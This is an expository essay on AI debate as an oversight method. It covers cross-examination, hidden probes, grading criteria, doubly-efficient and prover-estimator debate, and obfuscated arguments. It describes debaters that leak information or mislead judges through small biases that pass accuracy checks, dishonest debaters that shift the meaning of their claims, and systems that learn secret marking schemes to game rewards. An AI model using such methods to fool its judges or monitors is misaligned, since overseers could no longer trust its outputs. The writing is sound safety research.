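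The latent objective they analyse is *hidden-hypothesis disclosure*. This is a different use of "disclosure" from telling participants the decisive question. It means the amount of information that the judge's view of the debate reveals about some hypothesis outside the task. If *Q* is the hypothesis, *X* is the input to the debate and *S* is everything the judge sees, the amount is the mutual information between *Q* and *S* given *X*:

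*I*(*Q*; *S* | *X*) = *H*(*Q* | *X*) − *H*(*Q* | *X*, *S*).

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes a person's uncertainty about the hypothesis when they know only the input, and subtracts the average uncertainty that remains once they also see what the judge sees.

Suppose neglect and flooding are equally likely to have damaged the bridge, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the cause. After the debate, an ideal reader of the transcript would put the chance of neglect at 80% in half of all cases and at 20% in the other half. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits, so the debate has revealed about 0.28 bits about the cause. In every case, the verdict is that the bridge is unsafe, which is correct.

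A correct verdict does not usefully limit this amount, because many different transcripts can support the same verdict. The debater still chooses which true claims to make, how to frame them and how to order them. A developer who learns that the verdict is right learns nothing about how the debater made those choices. In the bridge example, the transcript could reveal anything from nothing to the full bit.

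Holland and colleagues prove their results for a form of debate designed to check very long computations efficiently. At each step, one debater reports a probability for the next result, and an opponent accepts or challenges the report. The judge examines only a challenged step. The debater estimates the probabilities from samples, so even honest reports contain small errors. The judge has to tolerate errors of that size, which gives a debater a little freedom in what it reports.

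They show that a debater can use this freedom with little effect on its chance of winning, which stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives a positive result. Each report may reveal almost nothing about the hidden hypothesis, but the information adds up, just as many tosses reveal a slight bias in a coin. The total grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until the transcript has revealed a substantial share of what there was to learn. Checking each report for accuracy does not prevent this, because each one is accurate enough to pass.

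These are mathematical results about a debater that deliberately pursues a latent objective. They hold if the opponent is honest, the steps of the computation are reasonably unpredictable and the hidden hypothesis is initially uncertain. Holland and colleagues did not test language models, so the results show that a protocol can allow this behaviour, but not how often it occurs.

As a partial remedy, they let the opponent challenge a run of recent reports as well as a single one. The judge then checks whether the reports in this sliding window deviated from the truth in one direction on average. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many rounds and a persistent bias does not, so a longer window can detect a smaller bias. With a window of 100 rounds, the smallest bias their guarantee covers is a tenth of that with a window of one. When the debater's claim is true, an unbiased debater still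 wins with probability at least 3/5, and one with a persistent bias above the threshold wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has to do more work, because it may need to check every round in the window.

The check limits only the strategy that Holland and colleagues analysed, and they state that it does not make the transcript confidential. The check compares numerical reports with the correct probabilities, so it would not help much with the bridge, where the debater's evidence is accurate but selectively chosen. Rewarding accurate reports would not be enough either, because the debater may gain more from the latent objective than from the reward.

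The measure can also miss hints that mislead the judge. Suppose the debater hints at neglect in every debate, whatever damaged the bridge. The transcript then carries no information about the cause, so hidden-hypothesis disclosure is zero. An ideal reader who knew the debater's habits would ignore the hints, but an ordinary judge might well believe them. In a footnote, Holland and colleagues mention measuring instead how close the judge's beliefs come to the ones the debater wants it to have. That seems nearer to what a developer should worry about, although it requires knowing how a particular judge forms beliefs.

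How much this matters depends on what happens to the transcript. When Kenton and colleagues deploy the model, they keep only the solver's first response from the debate. Training never changes their judge, so a stray belief it forms about one problem is unlikely to affect anything else. A human judge, however, remembers what the debaters wrote, and a company may keep transcripts for audits or reuse them. Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access to transcripts, shortening debates or changing how precisely debaters report, but each change could affect the accuracy of the verdict and would need its own analysis.

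An issue can still escape contest in this way when the question is announced. Everyone in the bridge debate knows that the question is safety, and the clearer this is, the less reason the opponent has to spend its limited space on maintenance. Suppose the city council later rereads the transcript to decide whether to sue the maintenance contractor. The cause of the damage is now a decisive question, but the only evidence about it comes from a debate in which nobody had a reason to challenge the claim about maintenance. If the council had told the debaters about this second use in advance and rewarded one of them for disputing the cause, the claim would have faced some opposition before anyone relied on it.

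## What can be kept from participants without harm

A participant who knows exactly what the judge will check can prepare for that and neglect everything else. Suppose the company tests the invoice patch by running the export on twenty customers' histories. An agent that knows which twenty can write a patch that works for them but crashes for other customers. If the company draws the twenty at random after the agent submits the patch, a patch that crashes for one customer in ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing every test.

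The agent knows that the export must work for every customer, and the company withholds only the names of the customers whose records it will use to test it. The *claim* is what the participants dispute, and a *probe* is one particular test of it, such as a record or a follow-up question. The company can hide the next probe even when everyone knows the claim.

As a rough test, a secret is harmless if learning it wouldn't change what an honest participant does. An agent that has really fixed the export submits the same patch whichever records are checked. But an honest defender who learns that the verdict depends on data exposure will argue about the log, so hiding that issue is harmful. The test is only rough because agents have limited time, and even an honest agent that couldn't check every kind of history would concentrate on the twenty it knew about.

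### Questioning a copy that does not know why

Barnes and colleagues used this kind of secrecy against debaters who changed the meaning of their claims under challenge, as in the iceberg debate. Under their cross-examination rules, a debater can use its turn to ask about something its opponent wrote earlier instead of making an argument. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters. The copy has the topic of the debate and what both sides had said by then, but it isn't given what happened afterwards or told which part of its argument the questioner means to attack.

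They illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. It defends that number by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are, and then that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but 5 has already been counted among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The dishonest debater would like to choose a meaning after seeing the attack, but its copy has to choose before seeing it. The copy excludes 5, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

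A dishonest debater who answered at random would probably be caught, because the questioner may put the same question to about ten copies of the debater and needs only two conflicting answers to show the judge. If each copy picks one of two meanings with equal probability, all ten will agree only once in 512 attempts on average.

The same rule can hurt an honest debater, because the questioner chooses which answers to show. If an honest copy misreads a question one time in twenty, ten attempts produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would remove most of the unfairness, but the judge would have more to read.

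A copy can also refuse to choose, or object that the question makes no sense. Barnes and colleagues hope the questioner can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. They concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers designed substitutes for copying. In one version, if an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters go back to the earlier round, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. In another, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. A debater who suspects that the opponent has tailored an answer can challenge it. The opponent's partner then answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate, and the challenger's partner guesses which answer came from the absent partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger's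 side wins the whole debate. The researchers had not tried this version when they wrote, and one commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any side that expects to lose should challenge.

Evidence that cross-examination works in practice is limited. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several of their physics debates, but only as an informal impression. They also worried about training, because a dishonest debater's copies must agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to the opponent, which is a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Partners who choose different moves lose, and they cannot coordinate privately. They think this game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle.

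### What the step from PSPACE to NEXP means

Barnes and colleagues also argue from theory that cross-examination should help, because it raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. These are classes of problems, grouped by the resources a computer needs to solve or check them.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) gives the example of a game on a map of one-way roads. Two players take turns moving a marker along a road that neither has used, and whoever cannot move loses. A computer can work out who should win by trying one line of play after another, and it needs to remember only the line it is on. Ordinary debate, in which both sides see everything, is also a game of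 this kind. The transcript is the line of play, and it has to be short enough for the judge to read.

NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. For a problem of length 50, the proof could be about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) lines long, which is more than any judge could read. Cross-examination makes a debater answer questions as if it had written the whole proof, so the judge can inspect a few lines of it.

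Suppose the computation in the earlier example, whose states are too long for the judge to read, has 2⁵⁰ steps. If copies of the dishonest debater would describe the halfway state consistently, their answers determine what that state is, so the honest debater can tell which half to challenge. After fifty such challenges, the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check because it involves only a few digits. If the dishonest debater changes one of those digits to make the step correct, a copy from the start of the debate will probably contradict it.

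This argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, each of which can predict how copies of the other would answer. Real copies that argue opposite sides may work on different parts of the problem and be much less able to predict each other's answers. Complexity theorists generally believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but no one has proved it. The result is a reason to try cross-examination, but it doesn't predict how much a particular model would gain from it.

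### A test that depends on a hidden coin

The benefit of a hidden probe is easiest to see in a problem about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Four dots joined in a row are not isomorphic to one dot joined to three others, because no dot in the row has three lines. In large graphs the difference can be very hard to find, and no known method is fast in every case.

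Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, use a test by which a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weaker verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic. Both have the graphs in front of them. One round goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
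3. The prover has to say which graph the verifier chose.

If the graphs really differ, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a prover able to tell graphs apart is right every time. If the graphs are isomorphic, the verifier is equally likely to produce any given shuffled graph *H* from either one. By Bayes' rule,

P(coin = 1 | *H*) = (½ × P(*H* | graph 1)) / (½ × P(*H* | graph 1) + ½ × P(*H* | graph 0)) = ½.

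The prover can do no better than guess. The verifier accepts the claim only if the prover is right every time, so a false claim passes *k* independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million after twenty rounds. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all the shuffled graphs at once, which gives the same bound.

A prover that could see the coin would pass every round, whether or not its claim was true. But the prover still needs to know the claim. If it received shuffled graphs without knowing what it had to say about them, it would often fail even when the graphs differed.

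### When an open coin is as good as a hidden one

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that with a single prover, a verifier that reveals every coin toss can settle exactly the same problems as one that may hide them. But the verifier that reveals its tosses needs a different test for the graph problem, because the original test would be worthless if the prover saw the coin.

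The substitute relies on approximate counting, which Sudan and Oshman (2009) cover in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course on complexity theory. Suppose two graphs each have ten dots and no symmetries. Each graph then has 10!, or 3,628,800, relabelled versions. If the graphs are isomorphic, they share the same versions, and if they are not, there are twice as many in total. The verifier announces a random rule that sorts all possible graphs into four times 10! bins, then names one bin at random. The prover has to produce a version of either graph that falls into that bin. With an ideally random rule, the prover can do this about 39% of the time if the graphs are not isomorphic and about 22% if they are, so a few hundred attempts make the difference clear.

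The prover sees both the rule and the bin, but too late to benefit, because the two graphs have already fixed the number of versions. A probe that the prover could not have predicted can therefore replace one that it never sees.

However, *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* notes that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion from hidden to public coins makes an honest prover's running time grow faster than any polynomial, so a developer who has to pay for that computation may still prefer a hidden coin. Hidden coins also help some very weak verifiers. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* shows that even a constant number of them considerably enlarges the set of claims that a verifier with a small, fixed memory can check. Human and model judges are not much like such machines, so this is at most a hint that weaker judges gain more from secrecy.

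Unpredictable probes can also save a judge's time in a debate. Feigenbaum describes debates in which the referee reads only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the transcript is. The debaters know what they are arguing about but not which bits the referee will read, so they encode their arguments so that errors are likely to show up wherever the referee looks. The side arguing "yes" always wins if it is right, and loses with probability at least two-thirds if it is wrong.

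In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Alice writes out the judge's whole computation, her opponent Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that part. The method works even if Alice knows this in advance, because Bob chooses the part after she has written everything down. Prover–estimator debate, another recent protocol, also depends on who commits first.

### Competing provers

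With two provers on opposite sides, hiding information can do more than save effort. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games in which one player claims that the answer is "yes", the other claims "no", and a referee with limited computing time decides between them. In Feigenbaum's later account, each player sends its moves privately to the referee, who chooses what to pass on. The power of the game depends on what the players see and remember:

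| What the players see and remember | Problems that the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| Both see every move | PSPACE |
| Some moves are hidden, both remember what they saw, one round | PSPACE |
| Some moves are hidden, both remember what they saw, many rounds | EXP |
| The "yes" player cannot remember everything, and the "no" player can | NEXP |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It lies between PSPACE and NEXP, although nobody has proved that the three classes differ. Feige and Kilian showed that a game of many rounds with hidden moves can decide every problem in EXP. Koller and Megiddo had already shown that such games cannot decide any problem outside EXP, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts.

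Hidden moves make a game harder to analyse because a player has to act the same way in every position that looks the same to it. A computer analysing the game with the marker can judge one line of play at a time and forget the others, but with hidden moves it has to consider many lines together and work out how often the players should bluff. The referee can use that extra complexity to settle harder problems.

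The last row of the table looks much like cross-examination. A player that cannot remember earlier rounds, like a copy that knows nothing of later ones, cannot adjust its answer to everything else its side has said. Both arrangements lead to NEXP.

In all of these results, the disputed input is common knowledge. Feigenbaum puts it on a tape that both players and the referee can read. The players also know what property they are arguing about, with one asserting it and the other denying it. Because the theorems assume that the claim is disclosed, they can't prove that disclosure is necessary. But they don't support a developer who wants to hide the claim, because every benefit of secrecy they establish comes from hiding coins, moves or memories.

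### Hidden grading criteria

A developer who grades an AI system's work against a list of criteria has good reason to keep the list private. If one item gives a point for discussing unusual cases, a system that knows this may add a paragraph about them without having checked any. The theorems do not settle whether the developer may hide the list, because criteria help define which answers count as right. In the graph problem, the criteria are more like the definition of isomorphism than the coin.

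Some criteria only test a standard that participants already know, and these can be kept private without harm. If a company has announced that its invoice export must work for every customer, it can privately plan to test a customer whose invoices use an old numbering format. Anyone who understood the announced standard would accept that as a fair test. A rule against customer names in logs that contractors can read does not follow from that standard, so hiding the rule hides part of what the work will be judged on, even if the rule appears on the same list as the test records.

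The rule about unproved citations in the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is also part of the standard. An honest solver who knew the rule would add the missing proof, so keeping it secret changes what honest solvers do. A developer who worries that systems will follow the wording of such a rule but not its purpose can announce the purpose, which is that every important step needs support, and still hide which steps the judge will examine.

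Rules for interpreting the debaters' moves are part of the standard too. Barnes and colleagues were unsure how a judge should treat an objection that a debater concedes. The right interpretation depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect the judge to interpret a concession. They point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an incentive to raise any objection with a better chance than that. If the defender of the patch concedes a minor objection only to save space, but the judge secretly treats every concession as evidence that the patch is faulty, the judge will wrongly count the concession against the patch.

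The hardest criteria to hide without harm are the ones that reasonable people would dispute. For example, people could disagree about whether a log counts as exposed if contractors who have signed a confidentiality agreement can read it. The company may have written "yes" into its private list without much thought. The defender might have a good argument for "no" but will never have an occasion to make it. Adding secret test cases would not reveal the mistake, because the judge would apply the same rule to all of them.

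Debaters that have no part in the assessment can contest the rule in place of the agent being assessed. The company could have them debate whether such contractors count, and then keep the detailed marking scheme secret. It would still have to tell the agent that data exposure matters. But if the same model plays every role in training, the separate debate may reveal the scheme to the agent.

A marking scheme is also harder to keep secret than a coin toss. The verifier in the graph test tosses a new coin each round, so the prover can't use earlier rounds to predict the next toss. But a developer reuses the same scheme, so the system can learn it from the rewards. Eventually the system may write the paragraph about unusual cases in every submission despite the secrecy, and nobody outside the company will have had a chance to object that the paragraph is a poor sign of careful work.

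## Protocols that narrow a dispute to one named claim

In some debate protocols, the participants name the point that will decide the verdict, and the judge rules on that point alone. The basis for the verdict therefore can't surprise either debater, within the dispute they were given. Irving and colleagues began the theory of such protocols in 2018, and much of the later work is about whether an honest debater with limited computing power can win under them.

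### The recursive rules of 2019

Barnes and colleagues adopted rules of this kind because, in free-text debates, the dishonest debater kept steering the discussion away from the weak part of its case. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round goes like this:

1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four short claims each.
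2. Each raises objections to the other's argument, either to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each concedes or challenges every objection against it. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it, and that decision settles the whole debate.

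The team's debate about prime numbers narrowed in this way from how many primes there are up to 20 to how many lie between 5 and 10. A judge can settle the second question by checking a handful of numbers.

A debater can concede an objection to a harmless mistake and continue, so trivial mistakes don't decide the outcome. If it challenges the objection instead, it knowingly stakes the entire debate on that objection. Both debaters therefore start each new round knowing what the verdict now depends on, and they get another turn to argue about it. The disclosure is less complete in the final round, because the judge compares two short arguments and the debaters can't be sure which supporting claim will matter most.

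The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They thought these rules were their most promising set, but had not shown that the rules met that target.

### One disputed step in a long computation

The original theory of debate assumed that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which an honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less effort than either debater.

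In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only whether that step follows from the earlier steps it uses. Alice wins if it does, and otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose Alice claims that eight invoices add up to £82, when the true total is £72:

| Step | Amount added | Alice's running total | Does it follow from the line above? |
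|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 | 34 | Yes |
| 4 | 9 | 43 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 57 | No |
| 6 | 11 | 68 | Yes |
| 7 | 8 | 76 | Yes |
| 8 | 6 | 82 | Yes |

Every total from step 5 onwards is wrong, but only step 5 contains a mistake, so Bob has to name that step. If he names step 7, the judge sees that 68 plus 8 is 76 and rules for Alice. Bob can find the right step by adding up the invoices himself, and the judge then only has to add 43 and 4.

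In another version, Alice doesn't have to write everything out, because the dispute is repeatedly halved, as in the earlier example of a computation with 2⁵⁰ steps. She first states only the total halfway through, 43, and Bob picks the second half. She then gives the total after six steps, 68, and he picks steps 5 and 6. She gives 57 as the total after step 5, and he disputes the move from 43 to 57. Alice can move the mistake along the way, but she can't remove it while the final total is wrong.

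Many steps in real work call for judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and gives the debaters a plan. The debaters must search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Alice states a probability, such as 3/4, that a person would say it does. Bob can accept this estimate or stop the debate there. If he stops it, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to her estimate. If he never stops the debate, the judge accepts Alice's result.

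Under the main theorem, the number of human ratings need not grow with the length of the computation. The number depends on *K*, which measures how much small shifts in human judgement can change the final answer. In the proof, the judge collects 192*d*² ln 100 ratings of the disputed step, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1, that comes to about 20 million, so a constant number of ratings can still be large, although the constants were presumably chosen to suit the proof and a practical version could use far fewer. If any single judgement in an argument might overturn the result, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the number of ratings then grows with the length of the computation.

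After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate, but without human raters. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. Bob's silence is evidence that Alice carried out the plan correctly, but not that the plan was good.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Except in the halving version, Alice has to write out a complete argument that a person could have checked. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system submitting a large software change would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate requires less work because Alice expands only the part that Bob disputes, but it relies on Bob knowing which part to dispute.

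Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor from 2 to 89, so she splits those numbers into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of the four claims is false, because 8,051 is 83 times 97. Bob can find the 83 by trying one division after another, so he challenges the claim about the range from 68 to 89.

Now suppose the number is the product of two random primes, each hundreds of digits long. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, and RSA encryption depends on this. But the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding a factor. So Alice and Bob both know that one of her ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which. If she splits the search into ten ranges each time and only one contains a factor, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right each time and a one-in-a-million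 chance of guessing right six times in a row.

This is an *obfuscated argument*, one that is very large and slightly flawed. Barnes and colleagues had not solved the problem such arguments pose. The problem arose in human debates before anyone had a theory of it, which suggests that trained systems might come across it too.

In the software patch example, the company knew that data exposure would decide the matter but didn't tell the debaters. Here nobody is withholding the decisive step. It exists, but Bob can't find it, and Alice may not be able to either. A disclosure rule can't help when nobody has the information.

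The rules can't let Bob win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about every correct argument. In the prime number example, an honest Bob could run the Miller–Rabin test in front of the judge if the rules let him make his own case. The example is useful for its structure, but the problem is harder when the honest side has no such shortcut.

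### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice is the *prover*, who breaks claims into subclaims. Bob is the *estimator*, who only gives probabilities. When a round begins, Bob has already stated a probability that the current claim is true. The round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
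2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one bears on the truth of another.
4. A trusted random draw picks a set of answers according to those probabilities. If they would make the current claim true, the outcome is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Alice gains or loses the difference between the outcome and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she predicted the direction correctly.
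5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Alice commits to her subclaims, then Bob commits to his probabilities, and then Alice chooses where to continue. In earlier recursive protocols, Bob chose where to continue, so he had to know where the flaw was.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, her conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, even though he is certain the conclusion is false. He has to say how the subclaims are connected, because treating them as independent would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true.

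Alice now has to pick a subclaim on which Bob is wrong. Suppose she picks one at random and calls his 90% estimate too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Calling the estimate too high does no better. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can hardly tell from the truth. He needs more computation than she does, and their upper bound on how much contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. A trained model might manage with much less, but the proof doesn't provide a way to build one. It shows that Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure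 that needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him.

### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob still says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice gains just 0.1 by picking any one of them and calling his 90% too low. A correct argument of this kind therefore looks much like an obfuscated one.

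Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a *stable* argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong when each subclaim's answer has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. For the argument with ten necessary subclaims, *ρ* is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

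By comparison, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and 60 of 90 studies are favourable. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If Bob denies the conclusion, he must therefore give the favourable studies an average chance of error of at least 15/60, or a quarter, so *ρ* is 4. His probabilities are now very inaccurate, and Alice can profit from that.

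The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* each round. Bob may lie consistently for several rounds, but eventually either he gives probabilities that conflict with his earlier ones or the human judge contradicts him. An honest Alice then gains more than she has lost in all the earlier rounds.

If Alice's only argument is unstable, she loses even when she is right. The protocol may therefore reject some correct answers, but it doesn't need stability to protect against false ones. How much this restricts its use depends on the subject. A mathematical proof needs every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to software that checks proofs. Claims in code review often depend on every part too. A claim that the patch satisfies all forty items of the company's policy has *ρ* = 40 if Alice breaks it into one subclaim per item. She would do better with overlapping tests for each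 item, so that doubts about a single test would not overturn the conclusion.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main result. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and fixed it. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions but may fail on a particular one. It also assumes that training settles Alice's strategy first and then finds Bob's best reply, which is harder to arrange than training both towards strategies that are good against any opponent.

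### Picking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, removed both limitations. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she also has to say which are true. Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that.

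To choose the odds, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. Complexity theorists call this minimum the *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals *ρ*. In the drug example, it takes 15 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each of the 60 favourable studies gets a weight of 1/15 and the sum is 4.

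If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong must be enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of 4. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one, even if he has read none of the studies. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one error would be enough to overturn the conclusion. Each of the 50 would then need a weight of 1, for a total of 50, and Alice would lose under any limit below 50, whether or not her conclusion was true.

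The chance of landing on a false subclaim shrinks with each round. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, a dishonest Alice may lose only one debate in 64. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single defeat exposes a false claim. Over about 293 debates, a dishonest Alice would have a 99% chance of losing at least once. If every claim had 90 subclaims, checking every third-level subclaim instead would mean answering 729,000 questions.

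These figures assume a judge who never makes a mistake. If the judge answers one question in a hundred wrongly at random, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 debates. One could count defeats instead of stopping at the first, but distinguishing a defeat rate of 1% from one of about 2.5% takes more debates.

Unlike its predecessor, the protocol has a guarantee for every individual question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues show that no protocol of this type can do much better. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see all the subclaims but can learn about human judgement only by asking one question at a time. If every breakdown has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the bottom-level questions are all different, a checker who is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × *ρ*ᵈ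 questions, where *d* is the number of rounds. For *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this means at least 52 questions. A better protocol would have to exploit a regularity in how people judge or a limit on what Alice can compute.

Some arguments of this sort don't need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a single AI system that proves the result of a computation to a judge, again with access to human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, one of the paper's methods works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. Everyone has to agree on the whole computation before the proof starts.

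### Debaters who do not know the judge's rule

The protocols described so far assume that the debaters have a very good idea of how the judge would answer any question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters know only that the judge's rule belongs to a certain set of possible rules. They debate one question after another and hear each verdict, but they never find out the right answers. The *Proposer* suggests an answer and argues for it, and the *Responder* replies. The aim is for the Proposer to suggest as few wrong answers as possible.

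In one of their examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The Proposer gives an answer and uses one of two arguments. The judge finds one argument conclusive, and when the Proposer uses it, the verdict is right whatever the Responder says. When the Proposer uses the other argument, the judge goes along with the Responder. At first, neither debater knows which argument the judge finds conclusive.

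Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the Proposer begins with "no" and the inconclusive argument. If the Responder replies "yes", the Proposer loses and tries something else. If the Responder always contradicts the Proposer, the Proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average before it finds the right answer and the conclusive argument. But if the Responder replies "no", the Proposer wins with a wrong answer and never changes it. The Proposer has a 1/4 chance of starting with this answer and argument, so on average the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

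A Responder might behave like this because the usual objective gives it no reason not to. That objective counts the rounds a Responder loses in the worst case, and it rates all Responders equally because each loses every round to a Proposer who is right and uses the conclusive argument. Lechner and colleagues propose ignoring the rounds that no Responder could have won. They construct a case in which, even with this change, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. However, their cooperating debaters both aim to find the right answer, and a developer who uses debate because the systems may be dishonest can't assume that.

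Wrong verdicts do more damage in this setting than in ordinary learning from labelled examples. In another of their cases, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge always follows the rule. If the judge breaks the rule in 100 rounds on average, the debaters can be made to suggest at least 150 wrong answers on average, whatever strategy they use.

This is probably the closest debate theory comes to an undisclosed ground of decision. If the set of possible rules includes one about data exposure, debaters may learn over many patches that the judge applies it. If the set lacks such a rule, the judge's rejections look like errors, and a few of them can badly mislead the debaters.

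### The claim at the top

All of these protocols start from a claim or question that every participant knows. In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters and the judge have the problem and the instructions for solving it, and one debater, Alice, claims that following the instructions gives the answer "yes". In prover–estimator debate and its successor, the participants also share a rule for combining subclaims. Lechner and colleagues hide the judge's rule but still announce the question in each round.

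Suppose the claim is that a patch stops the invoice export from crashing, and the patch also writes customers' names to a log that outside contractors can read. Bob can dispute any step of Alice's argument, and the protocol may help him find one false step among thousands. But the log has nothing to do with crashes, so it won't appear in any step. Alice can be honest and win, as the theorems guarantee, and the company still ends up with a patch that exposes private data.

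If the claim is instead that the patch complies with the company's review policy, the rule on personal data becomes one of the steps, which Bob can name and the judge can check. The company has then disclosed the issue by writing it into the claim before the debate began. The protocols can't find a requirement that the judge has in mind but nobody has written down. They are valuable to a company that has written its requirements down, because they can find the decisive item in a very long policy.

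In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes part of the instructions. The researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice proposes a plan and justifies it before carrying it out. Bob can then object that exam results after six weeks are a poor measure of learning. The researcher may really want to know whether to advise students to drink more coffee, which also depends on how coffee affects their sleep. Neither debater has a reason to mention sleep, because the question was only about learning.

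The theorems also treat the judge as a fixed procedure that looks only at the disputed step. A human judge checking a step about crashes might notice the log and reject the patch because of it. The verdict would then rest on an undisclosed issue, and the proofs would not apply.

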